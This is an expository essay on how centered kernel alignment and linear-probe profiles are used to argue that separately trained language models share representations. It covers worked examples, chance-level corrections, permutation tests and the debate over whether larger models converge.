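# Probe-profile similarity and CKA as evidence that language models share a representation

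## What is claimed, and the measurements offered for it

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers at each layer. Interpretability researchers often study these numbers to find out whether models trained separately by different teams come to represent things in the same way. Those who conclude that they do mostly offer two kinds of evidence. The first is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. The second comes from linear probes, which are small regressions or classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's internal numbers. If probes succeed and fail on the same properties in two models, researchers often take the matching pattern as a sign of a shared representation.

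Suppose a researcher feeds the names of several thousand places to two models and gets a CKA of 0.9. In both models, probes for latitude, longitude and population work well, probes for elevation work badly, and the scores level off at about the same depth. Do the models share a map of the world, meaning an arrangement of places by latitude and longitude?

A CKA of 0.9 is high for language models. The 276 pairs in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) score between 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and 0.92 on text from Wikipedia. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) treats values above 0.5 as "meaningful shared linear structure". In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families and concluded, partly from CKA, that the models share both the arrangement of concepts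 and the way context shifts it. In a probing study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) wrote that language models learn "literal world models". *From FusHa to Folk* (2026), a study of models for Arabic and its dialects, reports CKA and probe results side by side. Many people would therefore be inclined to say yes to the researcher with the place names, but whether they should depends on what CKA and probe-profile similarity measure.

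### Activations, probes and held-out R²

An activation is the vector of numbers a model produces at one layer and one token position for a given input. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a layer is one of the few dozen processing steps the model applies in turn. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, Meta's family of open models, and saved the activation on the last token of each name at every layer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Stacking the activations from one layer gives a matrix with one row per place and one column per number in the activation. CKA takes two such matrices, with the same places in the same rows, and a probe takes one matrix plus the places' true coordinates.

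A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. The researcher fits it on some of the items, the training set, and scores it on the rest, the test set. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) states the usual inference: high accuracy on held-out examples suggests that the model's representations encode the property. For latitude and longitude the standard choice is ridge regression. With X for the activations and T for the true coordinates, it picks the weights W that minimize

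‖T − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with several thousand weights per coordinate could easily overfit the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation within the training set, so the test places did not influence it.

The score is held-out R², with both sums running over the test items:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − mean)²

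A probe that places every test item exactly scores 1. Guessing the mean latitude for every place scores 0, and a probe with twice the squared error of that guess scores −1. Negative scores are fairly common and can have causes other than the model lacking the information.

### CKA on four places

Write X for one model's matrix and Y for the other's, and subtract from every column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA into the comparison of neural networks, give the linear version as

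CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX pairs a column from one model with a column from the other, and it is large, positive or negative, when the two columns vary together over the items. The denominator scales the result so that any representation scores 1 against itself.

Four places and two invented models with two features each are enough to do this by hand.

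| Place | Model A, column 1 | Model A, column 2 | Model B, column 1 | Model B, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Lima | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sydney | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Column 1 separates north from south in both models. Column 2 separates west from east in Model A. In Model B, it separates Vancouver and Sydney, where most people speak English, from Tokyo and Lima, and is unrelated to longitude. Every column already averages zero.

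Multiplying the two north–south columns entry by entry and adding up gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. The other three pairings across the models all give 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16² = 256. Within each model, the north–south column multiplied by itself gives 16, the other column by itself gives 4, and the two together give 0. So ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ both equal √(16² + 4²) = √272, and

CKA = 256 / 272 = 0.94

That score is higher than the 0.9 of the opening case, even though only one of the two models separates east from west. A linear regression recovers the east–west division exactly from model A's columns, but with model B's columns it can do no better than predicting the mean. The score is high because CKA weights what two models have in common by variance, and the north–south column has four times the variance of the east–west column.

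Kornblith and colleagues derive a second interpretation of the same number. Within each model, the dot product of two rows measures how similarly the model represents those two places. For Vancouver and Tokyo it is 3 in both models, and for Vancouver and Lima it is −3 in A and −5 in B. CKA is the cosine between the two models' complete tables of these dot products, and in this sense it compares how the models *arrange* their inputs.

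The CKA score stays the same if a model's feature axes are rotated or all its features are multiplied by one constant. Both properties are sensible because two training runs need not put latitude in the same column or on the same scale. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, rely on these properties to compare 30 training runs of the same small transformer, pair by pair, with a row for every token position in the test sentences. They caution that CKA alone does not identify which features the runs share.

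The score does change under other invertible linear maps, such as stretching only one column. For example, suppose a model C is a copy of A with the north–south column halved, to ±1, and the east–west column doubled, to ±2. A and C hold the same information, and a regression recovers both coordinates from either. Yet their CKA is 128 / 272 = 0.47, which is below the 0.5 standard of *Ventriloquist LLMs*, while A and B pass easily.

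Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons for not making the score invariant to stretching. They prove that any index with this wider invariance gives the same value for all full-rank representations when there are at least as many features as items, which makes it useless for wide networks and small datasets. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components, so the scale of a direction carries information. In their main test, which used ten image-recognition networks of identical design, CKA matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most about 15% for the indexes derived from canonical correlation, which were then the usual choice. This is solid evidence that CKA tracks something real about how networks process their inputs, but the test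 only measured how well CKA matches layers, which a researcher can do without knowing what the layers contain.

### Probe profiles

A single probe gives one number, and a probe profile is the list of a model's probe results across layers, target properties, or pairs of probe directions.

Training the same probe at every layer gives a profile of its performance by depth. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² rises through the first half of the layers and then flattens, in all three sizes of Llama-2. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) summarizes such curves by the depth of the peak and a "center of mass", the average layer index weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer. It divides both by the index of the last layer so that models of different depth can be compared on one scale. A model whose accuracy is the same at every layer gets a center of mass of 0.5, whether that accuracy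 is high or low.

To build a profile by target, a researcher probes the same layer for different properties. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, fitted linear models to hidden states to estimate economic variables, from the unemployment of US counties to the total assets of firms. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) applies FlashHolmes, a benchmark of nearly 200 probing datasets over 66 linguistic tasks, to language models of different sizes. The pattern of success and failure in the opening case is also a profile by target. Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets form a short one. Probes do worst on places within New York City in both the smallest and the largest Llama-2, and the two models' six published scores correlate at 0.98. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that probe scores for different targets "do not live on a common scale",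 so a higher score for one property than for another does not show that the property takes up more of the representation.

The remaining form uses the probes' directions. A probe's weights form a vector in activation space. The difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of texts is also such a vector, and it works as a simple classifier. Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, because the models may differ in width and will differ in their axes, but the angles between vectors within each model can be. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) took 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and built a vector for each pair from generated stories that express one side or the other. They did this for three models, computed the cosine between every two vectors within each model, and compared the resulting tables.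 The median correlation between models for a concept's row of 1,035 cosines was 0.987. They conclude that any one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts lie near which.

The literature has no single name for these comparisons. Scherbakov and colleagues call a concept's row its "similarity profile". Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, makes much the same comparison with 21 emotions and reports correlations between "representational dissimilarity matrices", a term borrowed from neuroscience. The correlations range from 0.74 to 0.92 across five model families, and Jeong describes the geometry as nearly identical. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) correlates tables of cosines between the vectors models assign to individual tokens, and uses the term "relative orientations".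 Profile similarity here means the correlation or cosine between two models' probe profiles, in any of these three forms.

### Five claims

"The models share a map" can mean several things, and the same CKA or profile similarity turns up in support of all of them. In rising order of how much they credit to the models:

1. The scores exceed chance. Unrelated representations of the same size would not score this high on these inputs.
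2. The two models arrange these inputs alike.
3. A probe can decode the property, here latitude and longitude, from each model.
4. Each model encodes this particular map, and not merely something that goes along with it.
5. Both models encode the map in the same way, and use it.

These claims do not form a strict hierarchy, since models A and C above fully satisfy decodability but do poorly on similar arrangement, while models A and B do the reverse. A researcher who wants to assert several of the claims needs evidence for each.

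A score of 0.9 cannot be interpreted without knowing what score to expect by chance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models with random weights.

Most of the argument over world models concerns the step from decodability to a particular map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe the rival explanation, in which a model registers only which country a place is in. A probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from the training labels and score very well on new places in familiar countries. The probe, rather than the model, would then supply the geography. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) argues more broadly that places in one region share vocabulary about language, climate and institutions, and that fixed word vectors, which reflect only which words occur together, already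 recover a good part of the coordinates.

Probes do not show whether a model uses the information they detect, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge about their own probes. Jeong's results suggest that models can represent emotions in similar ways and still behave very differently. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 are at opposite ends of a compliance test, but their emotion geometries correlate at 0.81.

Usama and Chang tried to separate similarity, decodability and use in one experiment, with 14 models and 800 reasoning problems. CKA between the models was 0.83 on problems that most of them solved and 0.90 on problems that most of them failed. A probe trained on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to another. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. They conclude that the models share information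 about correctness and barely use it. The low rate of changed answers is evidence against use of those particular directions. The evidence for sharing is weaker than the 66% suggests, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

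## Computing CKA against its chance level

Even when two models have nothing in common, their CKA is nearly always above zero, and it can be close to 1. To see this, we can use the four places again and match the rows of models A and B at random, so that Vancouver in one model may be paired with Lima in the other. The average CKA over all 24 possible matchings is 0.49, and 8 of them reach 0.94 or more, so the 0.94 for the correct matching is unremarkable.

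Even 200 inputs can be too few for a high CKA to be evidence of similarity. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) filled two matrices with independent random numbers, using 200 rows for the inputs and 8,192 columns for the features. The CKA between them was 0.976.

### Where the chance level comes from

CKA is the cosine between two tables of dot products, one from each model. The diagonal entries of each table compare an input with itself. They are squared lengths, so they are positive whatever the model has learned, and their products all raise the score. The off-diagonal entries of two unrelated models agree in sign about as often as they disagree, so their products roughly cancel. As a result, even unrelated models tend to have a CKA above zero.

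How much this matters depends on how many directions the activations spread over. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of a model's activations along its principal directions: the direction with the most variance, then the perpendicular direction with the next most, and so on. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the activations vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, PR equals k. Model A has two features, whose column variances are in the ratio 4 to 1. Its PR is (4 + 1)² / (4² + 1²) = 1.47, so it effectively has about one and a half dimensions.

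Now take n inputs and two independent models with the same variances. A typical centered activation has a squared length of about Σλ, so the n diagonal products contribute about n(Σλ)² to the numerator of the cosine, and the other products contribute almost nothing. The denominator also contains those n diagonal terms, plus roughly n² terms from pairs of different inputs. The dot product of two different inputs averages zero, but its square averages Σλ². Therefore

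CKA ≈ n(Σλ)² / (n(Σλ)² + n²Σλ²) = PR / (n + PR)

For Tang and colleagues' random matrices, this formula gives 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976, the value they measured. If the two models have different participation ratios, the chance level is the geometric mean of the values the formula gives for each model.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for shuffled data. The average CKA over all possible pairings is √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1), where each participation ratio (PR) is measured on the n inputs at hand. For the four places, that is 1.47 / 3 = 0.49. The two formulas agree closely in practice. They look different because a PR measured on n inputs can't exceed n − 1, and it is lower than the underlying PR when there are few inputs.

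### How large the bias is in real studies

With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 4,096, the chance level is 4,096 / 5,096 = 0.80. If the participation ratio is 50 instead, the chance level is 50 / 1,050 = 0.05. A CKA of 0.85 would be barely above chance in the first case and far above it in the second, and the two models might well have the same width.

Chance levels for language models tend to be lower than the models' widths suggest, because a modest number of directions carries most of the variance. Shi and colleagues measured participation ratios on 1,024 image captions. The highest value in any layer was 92 for the smallest Pythia model and 261 for OpenLLaMA 13B. On these captions, the chance level is 0.09 for two models with a participation ratio of 92 and 0.26 for two models with a ratio of 261.

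Tang and colleagues also tested real models. They study fingerprinting, or determining whether one model derives from another, and an existing fingerprinting method relies on CKA over 200 questions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, 14 in all, at layer 18. Pairs from different families, which do not derive from each other, had an average CKA of 0.718, which fell to 0.646 after correction for the bias. The average for pairs from the same family fell from 0.843 to 0.801. A chance level of about 0.2 would produce both drops, which implies a participation ratio of about 50. The bias therefore accounted for little of the similarity, even with only 200 inputs.

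The chance level can't account for the CKA of 0.9 in the opening case either. With 5,000 places and 4,096 features, it would be 0.45 in the worst case, where all the features vary equally and independently. With participation ratios like those Shi and colleagues measured, it would be about 0.05.

### More inputs, or a debiased estimator

The simplest way to lower the chance level is to use more inputs. To get it below 0.05, the number of inputs must be about 19 times the participation ratio, which means 950 inputs for a ratio of 50 and about 78,000 for a ratio of 4,096. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 place names would keep the chance level below 0.18 even in the worst case for their widest model. But more inputs aren't always available. A study that compares how models represent the world's countries is limited to about 200.

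The alternative is to leave the diagonal out. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe the standard way to do this, which goes back to an estimator from 2012. Start with the two tables of dot products, K and L, without centering, and set their diagonals to zero. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of row i in K and L. Then compute

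H(K, L) = [ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σrᵢ)(Σsᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σrᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term measures agreement over pairs of different inputs. The other two terms center the similarities without comparing any input with itself. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)).

Debiasing lowers the score from 0.976 to 0.001 on the random matrices of Tang and colleagues, but only from 0.94 to 0.88 on the four places. The average over the 24 pairings is now exactly zero, but single pairings still range from −0.85 to 1. Shi and colleagues prove that the standard deviation over random pairings is √(2 / (n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for 4 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. With 1,000 inputs, a debiased CKA of 0.1 is therefore far outside what chance would produce. With a handful of inputs, debiasing makes the chance average zero, but the score still has to be compared with the spread of random pairings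 around that average.

Papers use both "debiased" and "unbiased", but "debiased" is the better word. H is unbiased when the features are fixed, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They suggest measuring the distance between the two tables instead of their cosine, because the squared distance has an unbiased estimator.

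Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun and colleagues show that this happens when a study records only some of the features, as when neuroscientists record a sample of the neurons in a brain region. If two representations match perfectly and each has 300 effective dimensions, recording 200 features from each gives a debiased CKA of about 0.40. Language model researchers normally have every feature, but their estimates will also be too low if they keep only a random subset to save memory.

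### The permutation null

The remaining remedy is to find the chance level by experiment. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out a procedure that works for CKA and for any other similarity score:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing.
2. Leave one model's rows as they are, shuffle the other model's rows, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
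3. Sort all the scores, including the one for the correct pairing. With 200 shuffles and a 5% level, the threshold is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one, add one, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
5. Rescale the observed score as (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and set it to zero if it is negative.

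The p-value calculation counts the correct pairing along with the shuffles because it is also one of the possible pairings. With 200 shuffles, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

Suppose the observed CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.81, which is roughly what 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 4,096 would give. The rescaled score is 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21. If the threshold were 0.05, the rescaled score would be 0.84. The p-value could be 0.005 in both cases, so the rescaled score is worth reporting next to it. A cut-off chosen for raw scores, such as the 0.5 in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, doesn't apply to rescaled ones.

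If c is the chance level, the diagonal terms turn a debiased score s into roughly c + (1 − c)s. The rescaling in step 5 undoes this, using the threshold in place of c. Gröger and colleagues checked on synthetic data that their calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA. For a single pair of layers, the choice between them matters little. The permutation null is more useful for scores that have no debiasing formula, and it takes little compute, since shuffling a model's inputs only reorders a table already computed.

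The p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Grouped inputs can violate this. If a dataset contains ten sentences about each city, those sentences aren't independent, so the shuffle should keep each city's sentences together. Restricting the shuffle can also make the test stricter. Shuffling places only within their own country preserves any agreement between the models about countries, so a score has to reflect some agreement about places within countries to beat the shuffled scores.

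Xiong and colleagues object that an empirical zero point of this kind doesn't correct for a limited sample of inputs or neurons. That criticism is fair if the goal is to estimate how similar two systems are in general. The shuffled scores show what to expect when there is no relationship, but they don't provide an error bar for the measured similarity. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons to get one for their own distance.

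### Choosing the best of many layers

Most studies compare many pairs of layers, because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and many papers report only the highest score. Even if the layers were unrelated, the highest of 1,024 scores would be above the average. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic models made of random numbers. The highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, although the layers were unrelated in both cases.

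When the reported CKA is the maximum over all pairs of layers, the same selection has to be applied to the shuffled data. Each repetition shuffles the inputs of one model once, uses that order for all of its layers, computes CKA for every pair of layers, and keeps the maximum. The observed maximum is then compared with the maxima from a few hundred repetitions. The order has to be the same for every layer because the layers of a model resemble each other, and separate shuffles would destroy that resemblance. Gröger and colleagues found that testing each pair of layers separately and then picking the best result still leaves the inflation.

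The maximum CKA across layer pairs can rise by chance in two ways. When many pairs have similar scores, one may be high by luck. Layers also have different participation ratios, which give some pairs a much higher chance level than others. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the maximum was only 0.002 to 0.003 above the largest average chance level of any layer pair, and that this largest level was far above the chance level of many other pairs. In real models, then, luck adds very little to the threshold, and a few layers with high participation ratios determine most of it.

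One can also avoid the selection by showing every pair of layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025) do this for 24 language models in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, using mutual nearest-neighbor overlap instead of CKA. For each input, they list the 10 other inputs with the most similar activations in each of the two models being compared. The score is the fraction of the 10 that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs.

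For example, in a sample of 2,048 texts, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agree on 7 of the 10 nearest neighbors of a web page about ice climbing. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the page has 10 entirely different neighbors, 6 of which are also among its neighbors at layer 40 of the Gemma model. Across all the pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths agree best. This pattern is more informative than a single maximum, since a general upward bias would not put the high scores along the diagonal. However, the agreement may reflect superficial features, since many of the shared neighbors in the earlier layers are texts that end by asking the reader to follow someone on Twitter.

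The chance level of neighbor overlap is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors. Here it is 10 / 2,047, or 0.5%. Unlike CKA's chance level, it doesn't depend on the participation ratio, so it is the same for every layer of every model. This difference is central to a dispute about whether models are becoming more alike.

### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence was that neighbor overlap between vision and language models rises with the language model's capability. Other similarity scores, including CKA, show the same trend.

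More capable language models are usually also wider and deeper, so their chance levels may be higher too. Gröger and colleagues tested this with the original setup of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each combination, they took the best score over all pairs of layers and calibrated that maximum by permutation. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbor overlap, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

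All 204 combinations still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbor overlap, but the growth of CKA with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on which inputs are near each other. They don't think models converge on the distances between inputs. When they used a version of CKA that responds only to very close pairs of inputs, most combinations did no better than chance.

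Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration could have removed a real trend. The threshold for the maximum score depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers with the best score. In BLOOMZ, the best scores mostly came from the last tenth of the language model's layers, while the highest chance levels were in the first two layers in all but one model size. In such cases, calibration subtracts the chance level of layers that did not produce the best score.

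They used the same 1,024 pairs and 17 vision models, with four families of language models and 500 shuffles. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the score and language model size, then averaged these correlations across the vision models. A value of 1 means the score rises with every step in size, and −1 means it falls with every step.

| Language models | Best layers, raw CKA | Best layers, calibrated | Best layers, debiased CKA | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
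|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 5 sizes | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1, 3 sizes | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 sizes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 7 sizes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

On LLaMA-1, the best CKA rose with model size, but calibrated CKA fell. From the 7B to the 30B model, the best CKA rose by 0.014 while the threshold rose by 0.033. Shi and colleagues had predicted the thresholds from the individual models' participation ratios before computing any score between the new models and the vision models, so this part of their explanation is well supported. When they fixed the layers in advance, calibrated CKA rose with size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

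I find the debiased column most useful for judging who is right, because debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer. On BLOOMZ, debiased CKA rises with model size almost as steadily as raw CKA, which suggests that calibrating the maximum hid a real trend. On LLaMA-1, it falls with size, which suggests that the rise in raw CKA at the best layers came from the chance level, as Gröger and colleagues would say.

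The two papers' results on calibration are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues find that calibration changes the trend by at most 0.06 in any family, as one would expect with a chance level of zero, while Gröger and colleagues report a drop from 0.65 to −0.01 across their 204 combinations.

The reply also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. On Pythia, Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only about 0.03. The fixed-layer trends also depend on how the activations are preprocessed. The results in the table follow the original study, which clips extreme values before scaling each activation to unit length. Without the clipping, the trend for the middle layer of BLOOMZ reverses to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbor overlap, after subtracting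 the average shuffled score from each. All the language models on both sides of the dispute date from 2022 or 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

The chance level of neighbor overlap is easy to compute, but the scores are still hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. When k is fixed, a larger dataset contains closer neighbors, which are harder to match between two models. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, with k fixed at 10. For copies of one Pythia model trained from different random seeds, the overlap hardly changed. Two overlap scores are therefore comparable only if the studies used a similar ratio of k to dataset size.

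### What a pass establishes

A score that exceeds its permutation null shows that the models arrange the same inputs more similarly than they arrange mismatched ones. This is the weakest of the five claims, and the CKA of 0.9 for several thousand place names would almost certainly support it. Many other comparisons would too, including all 204 between vision and language models. Even untrained networks can exceed the null when they process the same texts.

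The test doesn't show what the models' representations have in common. Suppose the four-place example had 1,000 places in the same proportions, with a quarter of them like Vancouver, a quarter like Tokyo, and so on. The CKA between models A and B would still be 0.94, but the chance level would fall from 0.49 to less than 0.002, and shuffling would be unlikely to produce a score close to the observed one. Model B would still have no information about east and west.

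## Finding out what a high CKA consists of

Two models can have a CKA of 0.95 while most of what they represent is unrelated. This happens if one direction holds 30% of the variance in each model, every place has the same position along it in both, and the other 70% is split equally among 100 other directions in which the models have nothing in common.

CKA works with squared variances. The shared direction contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Each of the other directions has a variance of 0.007, so together they contribute 100 × 0.007² = 0.0049. Because they are unrelated between the models, this amount enters only the denominator:

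CKA = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0049) = 0.95

A regression from one model's activations to the other's would explain only 30% of the variance. If the shared direction tracks the length of a place's name, the CKA of 0.95 is not evidence that the models represent geography similarly.

Debiasing doesn't lower this score, and a permutation test doesn't show how little of their variance the models share. Both methods address whether the models have anything in common, and these two do. Each model has a participation ratio of 1 / 0.0949 = 10.5, so with 5,000 places the chance level is only 0.002. An even smaller shared part can produce a high score. A CKA of 0.9 requires sharing only 23% of the variance with 100 unrelated directions, or 9% with 1,000.

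Suppose the first model also has a map, in which latitude and longitude each take up 0.5% of the variance, and the unrelated directions take up correspondingly less. A probe with enough training places could recover both coordinates exactly. If the second model has the same map, CKA is 0.9498. If it has something unrelated in place of the map, CKA is 0.9493. These scores are too close to show whether the models share a map.

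If the models share only the map, which accounts for 1% of the variance, and the other 99% lies in 100 unrelated directions, CKA is 0.005 with or without debiasing. With 5,000 places, the debiased score would be significant in a permutation test, because scores from random pairings vary by only about 0.0003, but the test would not show what the models share.

Real models keep readable information in low-variance directions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on two datasets in turn. A linear probe could tell from the model's activations which dataset an item came from, but the two datasets overlapped completely along the two largest principal components. Even the ten largest components together accounted for less than 30% of the variance.

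### Early warnings

Researchers noticed both problems soon after CKA became popular. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they computed CKA between the reduced layer and the original. To judge whether the difference was noticeable, they compared this value with the CKA between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

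The score passed that standard only when 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, finds the rotation that brings one representation closest to the other and measures the remaining distance. It detected the loss once 85% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. But Procrustes was worse than CKA at matching layers across random seeds, so Ding and colleagues present it as a compromise between two kinds of error.

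Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that a single input can severely distort CKA. If two copies of a representation start out identical and a typical input in one copy is moved farther and farther from the rest, CKA between the copies approaches √PR / n, where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. With 5,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, that limit is 0.0014, even though the other 4,999 inputs have not moved. By the same arithmetic, an input that is an extreme outlier in both models pushes CKA toward 1, however much the models differ on the other inputs.

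Davari and colleagues also showed that they could raise or lower a network's CKA without changing its outputs much. CKA can still be useful, but these results mean that a researcher has to look at what a particular score consists of.

### Splitting the score by component

The most direct way to look is to write CKA as a sum over principal components. Let aᵢ be the variance of one model along its component i, and bⱼ the variance of the other along its component j. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, over all inputs, between positions along the two components. Then

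CKA = Σ aᵢ bⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbⱼ²)

where the sum in the numerator runs over every pair of components. Each term gives the contribution of one pair. In the example with the 30% direction, a single term, 0.3 × 0.3 × 1, makes up the whole numerator.

If a few terms dominate, the researcher can sort the inputs along those components and check what changes from one end to the other. It might be latitude, the number of tokens in the name, or whether the input is a city or a river. Correlating each component with the known properties of the inputs makes the check less subjective.

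The next step is to remove the largest component from each model, recompute CKA, and repeat with the two largest, the three largest, and so on. In the example, the score drops from 0.95 to 0 after the first removal, or to 0.01 if both models have the small map. Removal therefore shows how few components a high score depends on, but a map that both models share may still barely raise the score that remains.

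*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) reports such a series for a comparison between language models and brain recordings. The score is a rank correlation between a table of dissimilarities for the model and one for the brain. Before any removal, it was 0.075 for models trained on short English stories and 0.042 for untrained ones. Removing three components lowered the scores to 0.042 and 0.026, respectively. The trained models still scored higher, so their advantage did not depend entirely on a few large directions.

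Removing a component can also remove the content being tested for. In the four-place example, the largest component of both models was the north–south direction, which is half of the map. A drop in CKA counts against a shared map only if the removed component tracks something other than location.

### Outlier dimensions and anisotropy

In many language models, the largest component has little to do with the meaning of the text. Transformers tend to produce massive activations, which are very large values in a few columns at a few token positions, most often the first. The model directs attention there when it has nothing useful to attend to. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured ten models on Wikipedia text and found that one component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

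If a single component holds most of the variance in each of two models and picks out the same inputs in both, the rest of their activations have little effect on CKA. When the component's share is 70% in both models, CKA is at least 0.84. When it is 97% in both, as it is in GPT-2, CKA is at least 0.999.

Leaving out the first token of each text doesn't always work as a remedy. It cut the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A study that uses only the last token of each place name may also be affected. If the tokenizer adds no marker at the start of a text, a one-token name is in first position, and the massive activation may separate one-token names from longer ones.

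Delisle and Tan found that one large component can dominate a measure of explained variance, a problem that also affects CKA. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a large set of learned directions. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest component. They recommend handling that component separately, which is sensible for CKA too.

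Papers differ in how they handle outlier columns. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues delete the five highest-variance columns before computing CKA. This is simple, but it misses a large direction spread over many columns, and the right number of columns to delete differs between models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares how models represent negation in four languages, found that outlier columns substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages in two Gemma 3 models. In the Qwen and Llama models, deleting the largest column changed the average cosine by at most 0.002.

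Papers often discuss this as anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions. It can arise because all activations share a common offset or because their variance is concentrated in a few directions. CKA removes the offset by subtracting the column means, so of these two causes, only the concentration of variance can distort the CKA score.

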